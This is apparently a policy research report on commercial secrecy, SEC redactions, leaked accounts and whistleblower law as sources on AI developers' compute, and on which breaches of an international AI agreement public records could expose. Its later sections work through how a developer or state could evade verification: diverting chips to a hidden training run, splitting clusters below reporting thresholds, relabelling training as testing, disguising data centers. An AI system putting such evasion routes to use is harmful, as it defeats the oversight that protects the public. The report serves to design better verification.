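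The best-documented case of a large company evading a technical limit comes from the car industry. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced pollution only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers in West Virginia discovered this in 2014 by measuring emissions while driving the cars, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The company published audited accounts throughout, which might have reflected slightly lower engineering costs, but nobody could have inferred the software from them.

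xAI's turbines are a closer parallel, because they were part of an AI data center and exceeded what the company had permission to install. The company that overstated its power to the public at one Memphis site had more generating equipment than its permits allowed at the other. Its announcements didn't reveal the extra turbines. That took a chartered plane, and neighbors who were already worried enough to want somebody to look.

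## Commercial secrecy, and what reporters, courts and insiders bring out

The law lets AI companies keep most of their secrets. The legal protections differ mainly in who can lift them, so an outsider looking for a particular number needs to know which one applies. Courts, reporters and employees still reveal some numbers, and readers must judge how reliable those numbers are.

### Five forms of secrecy

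A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Chip prices and training methods can both qualify, and the owner doesn't have to register them. The law generally allows people to work out the same facts for themselves, but not to steal them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers.

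Trade secret law can limit what outsiders photograph from the air. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled against photographers who had flown over a half-built DuPont chemical plant for a client they wouldn't name, because the plant had no roof yet and their pictures could reveal a secret process. Analysts sometimes count server racks in images of data centers that don't have roofs yet. A company would probably struggle to win such a case against researchers who use satellite images that anyone can buy.

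A nondisclosure agreement binds only the people who sign it. Permitted redaction lets a company black out parts of a contract it files with the SEC. A company can also report only totals, giving one figure for many customers or sites without blacking anything out. Classification is different because a government decides what to keep secret. American agencies can classify only information the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it, so a developer's own research doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act treats them as secret no matter who produces them.

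| Form | What it covers | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its owner protects | The owner; a court or regulator, often without making it public; anyone who discovers it independently |
| Confidentiality contract | Whatever the parties agreed to keep private | The party it protects; a court that orders testimony or documents |
| Permitted redaction | Terms in a contract filed with the SEC | The company; SEC staff, by objecting |
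| Reporting only totals | The parts of a larger figure | The company; the SEC or accounting standard-setters, by requiring a breakdown; a customer or supplier, from its own side |
| Classification | Information that a government controls and considers harmful to release | The agency that classified it, or the president |

A company may keep a name out of its filings after publishing it elsewhere. Broadcom named Anthropic when it announced the financing of the TPU lease in June 2026, but its SEC filing on the deal mentions only "a customer," as Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Alphabet also discloses a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company," and readers have to use other documents to identify it as Anthropic.

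A company's secrets can also come out in other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, when Anthropic had not yet published a prospectus. Most came from investment funds listing what they owned. A few were more useful. In one, the data center company TeraWulf disclosed that it would lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years.

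### What Anthropic blacked out

Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K lets a company redact a contract term that is not material and that the company treats as private or confidential. Before 2019, companies had to ask the SEC for permission. Now they redact terms themselves and, as the law firm Troutman explains, mark the list of exhibits (the documents attached to a filing) and put a notice on the first page of the contract.

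The second condition follows *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each store received in food stamps. The Supreme Court held that commercial information can be confidential under freedom-of-information law if its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The SEC's redaction rule at first applied only if disclosure was likely to cause the company competitive harm. The agency later dropped that requirement, so a company no longer has to explain how a rival could use a number it redacts.

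SEC staff can still ask for the full contract and make the company justify its redactions. According to a guide by the law firm Skadden (2024), the company can ask the staff to keep the full copy confidential and then return or destroy it, so an official may read a chip price that the public never sees. The SEC publishes its letters only after a review ends. The staff's May letter to SpaceX about its unfiled Anthropic agreements became public on July 13, 2026, about a month after SpaceX sold its shares.

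Anthropic's October 26 prospectus came with 33 exhibits, which Rijo describes in detail. The Broadcom agreement still shows the $42 billion limit on the notes that finance Anthropic's chip rent and the 9% interest rate, which rises to 13% in what the contract calls a "Breach Period." Anthropic pays the interest by adding it to the debt every quarter, so after a year a note of $1 billion would have grown to

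$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^4 ≈ $1.093 billion

A reader can therefore calculate the interest to the dollar, but not how many chips the loan will pay for. Anthropic blacked out the price of each "chip pod," a group of connected chips. It also withheld the units of capacity that Amazon must deliver, the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding, and several prices at which notes convert into shares.

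An estimate of compute from a rental contract starts with

number of chips = total rent ÷ rent per chip

and then converts the chips into H100e. Each gap affects a different part of that estimate, or of a forecast built on it.

| What Anthropic withheld | What an outsider can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Price per chip pod | Turn the rent into a number of chips |
| Capacity units that unlock Amazon's funding | Tell how much compute Amazon had delivered when it released the money |
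| Revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding | Predict whether Anthropic will get the money to pay for more compute |
| Conversion prices | Work out future shareholdings, which don't affect compute |

The missing price matters most. A Reuters story of October 1, KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, put Anthropic's commitment for five years of TPU capacity at $125.2 billion. Spread evenly, that is

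$125.2 billion ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.9 million an hour

The rent covers equipment but not buildings or electricity, so it should be below the roughly $2.00 per H100e-hour that OpenAI seems to have paid for complete cloud service in 2025. If we guess a price of $1.50, Anthropic would get about 1.9 million H100e, and if we guess $0.75, it would get about 3.8 million. The difference between these estimates is larger than all the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

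Anthropic's lawyers called the unit price immaterial even in a contract of this size, presumably reasoning that investors care about the total bill, which the prospectus discloses. That is a fair reading of a rule written for investors, but it also shows why the rule serves other readers badly.

Some contracts were missing altogether. Rijo's list of the material contracts includes two office leases and a chip lease, but no cloud contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although the smallest of those was worth at least $44.9 billion. When a company doesn't attach a contract, readers depend entirely on the company's summary, whereas a blacked-out contract at least shows them that there is a price.

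### Data centers under other names

Data center developers often buy land through shell companies, which have no business of their own and whose names don't identify the owner. They may also ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Secrecy keeps the price of land down and makes it harder for rivals to follow the buyer's plans, but residents may have to respond to a project without knowing who is behind it.

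The best-documented dispute took place in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google bought land in 2005 through a company called Design LLC. City officials signed confidentiality agreements. In 2021 Google wanted to build two more data centers there, and The Oregonian newspaper asked the city how much water the existing ones used. The city refused, saying the figure was Google's trade secret. The county's district attorney, who decides such appeals in Oregon, ordered the city to release the figure. The city instead sued the newspaper, and Google paid the city's legal costs.

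After 13 months the city gave in and released records showing that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water and nearly three times as much as five years earlier. Water figures can help with compute estimates because many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water. Epoch AI used a water permit this way in its check on Google's Omaha site. The Oregonian succeeded because cities, unlike private landlords and water companies, have to answer public records requests.

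Companies also create new entities to finance chips, such as AI XPV Platform. On October 26, 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described another, a "newly formed special purpose vehicle" for chips that Anthropic will lease from 2027. The release named the customer and the banks but not the vehicle. Epoch AI explains that such a company keeps the lease, the equipment and the debt together so that lenders know what they have a claim on, so the aim is probably not to hide the chips. But these companies usually publish no accounts, and the best records of the hardware may therefore be available only to the lenders.

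### Classified work

SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings, even when other disclosure rules would require it. Instead, the company is supposed to file a government agency's statement that the information is classified. A defense contractor can therefore leave out a contract that it would otherwise have to attach.

A less familiar exemption, dating from 1977, is Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act. It lets the head of a federal agency, acting under the president's authority, issue a written order freeing a company from its duty to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls on matters of national security. Orders lapse after a year unless the agency renews them, and the agency must send the congressional intelligence committees a summary every year. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power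 to issue these orders. The exemption doesn't excuse lying to investors. The public has no way of knowing how often agencies use it.

Listed companies can also get permission to delay disclosing a cyberattack. They normally have four business days after deciding that the attack is material. The attorney general can allow a delay of up to 120 days in all if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, and the SEC can allow longer. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It told the public in July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. An AI developer could plausibly ask for the same delay if hackers stole a copy of its best model.

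If more frontier AI work became classified, outsiders would still see some of the money, as they do with Northrop Grumman's restricted programs. But a $100 million classified training run would be about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so they couldn't pick it out of the total.

Classifying a model would restrict other sources of evidence more than the developer's financial accounts. The developer couldn't publish a system card or attach the contract to its securities filings, and employees who described the work to a reporter could go to prison. Company records and leaks now fill some of each other's gaps, but classification would weaken both.

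### Testing the case for secrecy

The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for prices. If Amazon knew what Anthropic pays Google for each chip, it would have no reason to offer a much lower price. Published prices might also help suppliers avoid undercutting one another. Security is a good reason to hide the layout of a data center and the systems that protect its models, since a spy or saboteur could use both.

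Misuse is perhaps the most serious concern about publishing training methods. A method that makes models much more capable would help careless developers as well as careful ones, and nobody can take it back once it is published. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding evidence from METR's published reviews. People who want AI to advance more slowly should find this argument especially persuasive.

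But these arguments do much less to justify hiding a developer's total compute. One rounded figure per developer each year, published six months late, would reveal no training method or location. OpenAI published its power capacity for three years running, and CoreWeave has reported its own every quarter, apparently because both wanted to impress investors. Anthropic has already disclosed how it divides its compute spending, which may be more sensitive. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

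One objection is that a rival could combine total compute with the published bill to find the price. If Anthropic said that it had averaged 2.5 million H100e in the third quarter, a figure chosen only for illustration, then

$9.86 billion ÷ (2.5 million × 2,190 hours) ≈ $1.80 per H100e-hour

This figure is an average across several suppliers and many kinds of chip, so Amazon would learn little from it about what Google charges. Rivals could also infer from a sudden jump in compute that a large training run was coming, but a six-month delay would remove most of that advantage.

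Frontier developers already estimate each other's compute, as OpenAI did for Anthropic. Keeping the total secret probably hides it less effectively from rivals, who can afford to investigate and who use the same suppliers, than from researchers and voters.

The compute used for a single model is a harder case, because a rival could compare it with the model's abilities and learn how efficient the developer's methods were. The EU requires developers to give this figure to officials on request but not to the public, which looks like a reasonable compromise. California's SB 53 has a useful rule for disputed cases. Developers may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and they must keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's contracts with Broadcom carry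 only the standard legal notice.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI announced its confidential filing on June 8, 2026, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Its accounts leaked a week later.

Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from the company's audited financial statements.

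| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of serving customers ("cost of revenue") | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| All operating costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

The headline compares the net losses attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. A large part of the increase came from a $41.55 billion accounting charge, mostly related to OpenAI's change of legal structure. The operating loss, a better measure of how the business was doing, grew about 2.4 times.

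Zitron is a blogger and public relations consultant who has long argued that the AI boom is a bubble. He had told readers that a source's story might burst the bubble, and his article invites people to send him the audited accounts or cloud spending of any other large AI developer. The source's identity and motives are not publicly known.

Zitron's motive is less of a problem than it looks, because someone inventing or selecting figures to support him would be unlikely to choose ones that hurt one of his main arguments. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* points out that he had often said AI companies lose money on serving their customers. In the accounts, OpenAI had 28% of its revenue left after that cost in 2024 and 43% in 2025. These percentages leave out research, marketing and other costs, so they don't show that OpenAI has a sound business.

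The documents had also passed two checks, an audit and verification by the Financial Times, which received them from Zitron and published its own story. The newspaper's check shows that the documents were authentic, but confidence in the revenue itself comes from the audit. Stan (2026), reporting on the newspaper's story in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, adds that revenue beat the company's own target.

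OpenAI's public statements allow another rough check. Its finance chief had said that annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. If those figures describe the end of each year, steady dollar growth implies 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, and constant percentage growth implies about $11.6 billion. The audited figure of $13.07 billion is roughly consistent with these estimates.

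An earlier leak to Zitron shows why complete accounts are worth more than a fragment. In November 2025 he published documents showing that Microsoft had received about $866 million as its share of OpenAI's revenue in the first nine months of that year. The press had reported that Microsoft's share was 20%, so

$866 million ÷ 20% ≈ $4.3 billion

OpenAI would have needed about $8.7 billion in the last three months to reach $13 billion. Zitron accused it of greatly inflating its sales. The blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* notes that the audited accounts contradict this charge. TechCrunch, a technology news site, had reported when the documents came out that the $866 million was a net figure, after subtracting money that Microsoft owed OpenAI. So the leaked number could be accurate even if the revenue estimate was badly wrong.

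For compute, the most useful part of the 2026 leak is what Microsoft charged OpenAI in 2025. The total was $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for serving customers. Research was therefore

$10.59 billion ÷ ($10.59 billion + $6.05 billion) ≈ 64%

of the two together. Epoch AI's estimate, which it made before the accounts leaked, was that research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The leaked figures suggest a larger share, at least at Microsoft. But OpenAI had other suppliers, and the charges may include services other than compute.

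The accounts left much unexplained. Two days after the leak, Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote that it was "hard to know what to think." Zitron himself said he couldn't explain one large adjustment to the 2024 loss.

### Sworn testimony and a rival's memo

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in the spring of 2026 that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Lawsuits can bring out facts that no disclosure rule covers, because each side can demand the other's documents and question its executives under oath. Judges can seal trade secrets, but in California's federal courts a company usually must show "compelling reasons" to seal documents that matter to the outcome.

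Testimony is better evidence than an interview because lying under oath is a crime. But Brockman's number was a forecast, so he would have lied only if he didn't believe it. The forecast also helped OpenAI's defense that it had needed a for-profit arm to pay for enormous amounts of compute.

Epoch AI reports that $50 billion would be triple what OpenAI spent in 2025. That implies about $16.7 billion for 2025, close to the $16 billion in earlier press reports and to the $16.6 billion that Microsoft charged for research and serving customers. For 2026, the reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and operating loss of $12.3 billion imply costs of

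$6.7 billion + $12.3 billion = $19.0 billion

A quarter of Brockman's total is $12.5 billion, or 66% of OpenAI's costs for the quarter. In 2025 the same two Microsoft charges came to 49% of OpenAI's costs. His forecast is believable if compute took a growing share of costs or if much of the spending came late in the year. A firmer answer requires OpenAI's 2026 accounts.

In the third disclosure, an internal memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. As a large rival that deals with many of the same suppliers, OpenAI should be well informed. But its executives also like to show that they are ahead, so any bias would probably make Anthropic look smaller.

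Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025, while the memo's figures put its capacity at 74% of OpenAI's. The gap seems to suggest that Anthropic was even smaller than the memo indicates, but Epoch AI found the ratio of the bills surprisingly low and suggested that Anthropic's spending might have risen late in the year. Epoch's own estimate of Anthropic's compute relies partly on the memo, so it can't confirm the memo's figures.

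Anthropic's prospectus later made a better check possible. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13.2 billion a year. OpenAI spent $16 billion in 2025 on capacity that averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, if it grew steadily. So

OpenAI: $16 billion ÷ 1.25 gigawatts ≈ $12.8 billion per gigawatt each year

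Anthropic, if the memo was right: $13.2 billion ÷ 1.4 gigawatts ≈ $9.4 billion per gigawatt each year

The memo's figure is therefore right only if Anthropic paid about a quarter less per gigawatt than OpenAI. That is plausible, because Anthropic relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's own chips, while OpenAI mostly used Nvidia's more expensive ones. If Anthropic paid the same as OpenAI, it had only about one gigawatt.

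Leaks from documents that a company later publishes are the easiest to test. Reuters reported the $42 billion Broadcom loan disclosed in Anthropic's prospectus 25 days before the prospectus became public, and the published contract gave the same amount. The story's figure for leases was $125.2 billion, but the October 26 prospectus put leases for equipment from Broadcom at $161.2 billion, perhaps because Anthropic had signed more leases in the meantime.

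### Protection for people who talk

American law protects whistleblowers most when they report securities fraud to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids employers to punish them for it and, if the SEC imposes penalties of more than $1 million, offers them 10% to 30% of what it collects. The act covers employees of unlisted companies such as OpenAI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects people who report fraud internally, but mainly at listed companies and their contractors. Anthropic's employees gained that protection only when the company sold shares.

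Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from talking to the SEC. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story appeared. In July, unnamed whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged reports to regulators. A separate federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

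Most of these laws protect people who report illegal acts, but an employee might instead know that a model is dangerous, or that the company has exceeded a limit it accepted voluntarily. SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they tell the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. An engineer who installs chips might be the first to notice an undeclared training run, but probably doesn't qualify and would have to rely on California's general law for people who report illegal acts. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

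An employee takes a much bigger risk by talking to a reporter than by talking to an official. Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle newspaper about weak controls over the company's financial reporting, and Boeing fired them. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect disclosures to the press. Publishers are safer than their sources. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that a radio host could broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in recording it. Under these rulings, Zitron could probably publish OpenAI's accounts without much legal danger, while an employee who had sent them to him could lose a job and be sued for breach of contract.

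## Which breaches of an AI agreement these records could reveal

Researchers have designed several systems for checking whether governments and companies keep to an AI agreement, and company records play a small part in all of them. Unlike most readers of an annual report, the designers assume that somebody is trying to deceive the inspectors. Public records could still reveal some breaches, mainly those that require a lot of construction or money.

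### What the main proposals expect of open sources

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers methods for detecting two kinds of breach, unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. The text lists ten methods, but the summary table lists twelve because it adds national intelligence services and splits automatic reporting by chips into two. Six of the twelve need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite images, whistleblowers, intelligence services, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other three would use location tracking or automatic reporting built into the chips.

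None of the twelve methods consists of reading company accounts. Financial intelligence comes closest, but it relies on banks to tell the government about large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they now report suspected money laundering. A violator could buy through shell companies, and many purchases have an innocent explanation because the hardware has other uses. Wasil and colleagues expect such methods to help find large facilities, but they rely on inspectors and chip-based checks to establish what the chips inside are doing.

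Scher and Thiergart also expect a secret project to leave a money trail, but they would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onward. Owners would record each chip's location and every sale in a registry, and inspectors would visit to count the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat financial audits, suppliers' records and satellite images as supplements, because each covers too little or a determined violator could get around it. But evading a weak check can expose the violator to a stronger one. For example, a company that forges invoices needs cooperative accountants, and any of them might become a whistleblower.

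*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three. Only two of the eight use financial intelligence, while five would require reports on how chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the hardest part of the problem, and that they get harder to find as the compute needed for a breach falls.

How much company records can reveal depends on what the agreement restricts. The agreement might limit new data centers, a company's total compute or the size of a single training run, or it might pause certain research.

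### A limit on new data centers

Outsiders are most likely to catch a breach of this rule, because a company leaves records before the building is finished, when it leases or buys a site, orders power equipment and applies for permits. A large lease appears in the notes to the next quarterly report, about 40 to 130 days after the company signs it and often years before the data center opens. Satellite images can show the start of construction within weeks, if somebody knows where to look.

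Whether the spending stands out depends on the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart's figures put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The building would cost about $1.4 billion at roughly $11 million per megawatt, the industry benchmark implied by SpaceX's draft prospectus. The chips would cost another $2 billion at about $20,000 each, which is what Nvidia earned per H100e in 2025. The total of $3.4 billion is about a tenth of Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. It would be easy to miss in an ordinary quarter, but much harder after a general halt had brought spending down.

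Company accounts would not reveal small sites, and satellites would probably miss them too. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection from space at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e. A data center of that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building, while one a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or supermarket's. They cite a test in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, whose owners had not tried to hide them.

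A violator's easiest excuse would be that it signed the contract for a building before the agreement took effect. That would often be true, since Meta alone has hundreds of billions of dollars of leases that have not begun. The violator could also say that the building replaces an old site, provides ordinary cloud capacity, or belongs to another company. Negotiators could remove the first excuse by listing every existing project, with its location and megawatts, when the agreement starts.

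### A limit on a company's total compute

To check this rule, outsiders need a number that filings almost never contain, so they would have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI gives a 90% range for each developer, and a careful accuser would wait until the whole range was above the limit. If the ranges stay as wide, relative to the median, as they were for the end of 2025, then

excess needed for a clear breach = (median estimate ÷ bottom of the range) − 1

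For Anthropic, that is 1,190,000 ÷ 842,000 − 1, or about 41%. It would be about 57% for Google DeepMind but only 12% for SpaceXAI, whose data centers outsiders know well. A company could therefore exceed its limit by a third without giving outsiders firm evidence, unless its sites were unusually easy to study.

A credible accusation would probably take at least half a year from the breach. A developer whose compute triples or quadruples in a year takes three to four months to grow by 41%. Outsiders would then have to wait for the filings that cover those months, and someone would have to estimate the number of chips from dollars or megawatts.

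Much of the argument would then be about definitions. SpaceX counts installed chips, including some that may not be switched on. OpenAI could exclude chips that Microsoft runs to serve OpenAI's models. A company could also move some of its research to an affiliate with a separate limit. A well-written agreement could settle most of these questions, but the filings still wouldn't show which chips the definition covered.

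### A limit on the size of one training run

Suppose a developer secretly sets aside 100,000 H100s for 100 days and they do useful arithmetic at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The run performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

The peak speed here is for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI bases the H100e on the 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high, so a run that used 8-bit arithmetic with the same efficiency would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are well above the 10^26 at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

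These chips would be about 8% of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is about 1.5 million H100e wide, or 15 times the size of the hidden cluster, so public figures could not show the diversion. Even an exact total wouldn't reveal it, because the total would include the chips whether they were used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

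The run's cost would be no easier to detect. At $2.50 an hour, it would be about $600 million, which is 3.5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and about 6% of what its compute would cost over 100 days at that quarter's rate. Since the company's compute bill had just risen by 77% in three months, outsiders would not notice an amount that size, even if the accounts were completely accurate.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. With the same assumptions about speed, time and rent, a run would reach each limit with

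| Limit, in operations | H100s running for 100 days | Rent | Share of Anthropic's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | About 290 | $1.7 million | 0.02% |
| 10^25 | About 2,900 | $17 million | 0.2% |
| 10^27 | About 290,000 | $1.7 billion | 24% |

The strictest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would also require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. No financial record could help enforce such limits, since a well-paid engineer could almost afford a forbidden run. But a run of 10^27 operations might have visible effects, because a developer that took a quarter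 of its chips away from other work for three months might have to ration its customers' use and explain weak sales to investors.

The public would probably learn of a forbidden model only when the developer released it, and perhaps never if the developer kept it for internal use. If it did release the model, the developer could credit the model's abilities to better methods. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. A model that would have taken 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train last year might need only 1.2 × 10^26 now, so a model's unexpected strength is poor evidence that its training run was larger than expected. The developer could also describe one long run as several shorter ones.

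### A pause on certain research

Limits on compute become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would enforce this mainly through interviews and whistleblowers.

Company accounts could help check a broad pause. Research and development is a separate line in the income statement, and according to the leaked accounts it cost OpenAI $19.18 billion in 2025. If a developer had promised to stop frontier research and its next quarterly report showed unchanged research costs, investors and reporters would ask why. The company might answer that it had moved the staff and chips to safety or product work, and the accounts wouldn't show whether that was true.

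Company accounts would be useless for checking a narrow pause, such as one on teaching AI systems to do AI research. A team that tests whether a model can do a researcher's job builds many of the same tasks as a team that trains it to do that job, so the company could relabel the training as testing without moving anyone. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, did not get to check how the company divided its compute between work on abilities and work on safety.

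The best written evidence might be a company's own description of its plans. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it intends to use its models to build better models. If an agreement paused that research, repeating the statement would mean admitting a breach, so the company's lawyers would remove it.

### Three kinds of violator

A listed company might break a rule openly because it disputed what the rule meant or because its government had stopped enforcing it. Its filings would be excellent evidence of how large the breach was and when it began, and could help establish who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest expecting governments to find and report breaches on their own territory before international inspectors do, and treating a government's silence as a sign of complicity. If the company had disclosed the breach in its annual report, its government would struggle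 to claim that it didn't know.

To hide a single project, the same company would need no new chips, no new building and no false accounts. The main risk of exposure would come from the people who worked on it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. A secret project could be smaller, and AI systems now do more of the work, but somebody has to run the data center and approve the use of 100,000 chips. Company records would be useful mostly after somebody had talked, when an investigator could check that person's claims against the developer's known sites, suppliers and bills.

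A state program publishes no accounts, so its purchases could be found only in other companies' accounts. The chips for the 100,000-H100 example would cost about $2 billion, or 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. A state could spread the orders among server makers and small cloud companies, as smugglers already do. If the state had its own chipmaker, Western companies' records might show nothing.

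Sales records set a rough upper limit on how many AI chips a state could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to named owners. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. They consider a hidden cluster of that size difficult to build but impossible to rule out.

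Hiding the building may be the easier part. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100e on the seabed only under demanding conditions, largely because the chips need so much hands-on maintenance. Disguising the data center as an ordinary industrial building would be simpler. A state could also split the chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each, which Scher and Thiergart consider increasingly practical. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a determined state could afford to split the training run even if doing so raised its cost by 30%.

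Old sales records may be more useful to an agreement than new ones. Once inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, the main gap in their records will be chips sold before inspections began. Chipmakers' and server makers' sales records from those earlier years would be the closest thing to an inventory of those chips, and governments could start collecting them before agreeing on anything else.

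### Would companies still publish as much?

Much of what outsiders know about compute comes from companies that wanted to impress people. If an agreement limited compute, the power capacity figures that OpenAI has been publishing could be used as evidence in a prosecution, so OpenAI would have little to gain by continuing to publish them. Elon Musk would also have a good reason not to overstate his capacity by a gigawatt.

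An agreement could also distort the figures before it took effect. If negotiators based each company's limit on the compute it already had, companies would have reason to overstate their compute during the talks and understate it afterward. A company's reported growth might then stop on the day of signing, and outsiders might mistake the change in reporting for compliance.

Other pressures would favor disclosure. A company that kept to the limit would want proof that its rivals did too, and might publish more so that it could demand the same from them. Investors would want to know how the agreement affected growth, and the law would still require audited accounts. Most likely, dollar figures would stay about as good as they are now, while voluntary figures for chips, power and training would become scarcer and less reliable. Negotiators who want to use the voluntary figures should therefore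 make them compulsory in the agreement.

### A standard compute figure in company filings

The simplest reform would be to have companies state their compute in H100 equivalents in each annual and quarterly report. Data center owners would report how much they own and how much they rent out, and developers would report how much they use. An outsider could then track chips the way nuclear inspectors track nuclear material, adding deliveries and subtracting retired chips.

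Two companies would have to misreport the same chips to hide them, and auditors could check the figures against invoices and delivery records. The direct cost would be small because owners already track such expensive equipment.

This method could miss the hidden cluster in the example. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so an error of only 1% would be 200,000 H100e, twice the size of that cluster. The method would be most useful for checking limits on total compute, where the alternative is an estimate that could be wrong by 40% or more.

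Congress could require companies to disclose the figure even though they would call it immaterial and commercially sensitive, and rounding it and delaying its publication would protect most secrets. A better objection is that companies design products around whatever the rules measure, as Nvidia did when it made weaker chips for China under American export controls. The H100e counts only arithmetic speed, so a company could improve its chips' memory and connections without raising its reported compute. The requirement would also not cover unlisted developers, which still include OpenAI, or most companies outside the United States.

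### Reports to a regulator

The United States briefly had a requirement of this kind. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their safety tests and how they protected the finished model. Owners also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At the speed assumed for the hidden run, reaching that threshold takes exactly 100,000 H100s. A company could therefore have avoided the cluster report by splitting the chips between two sites, but it would still have had to report the training run.

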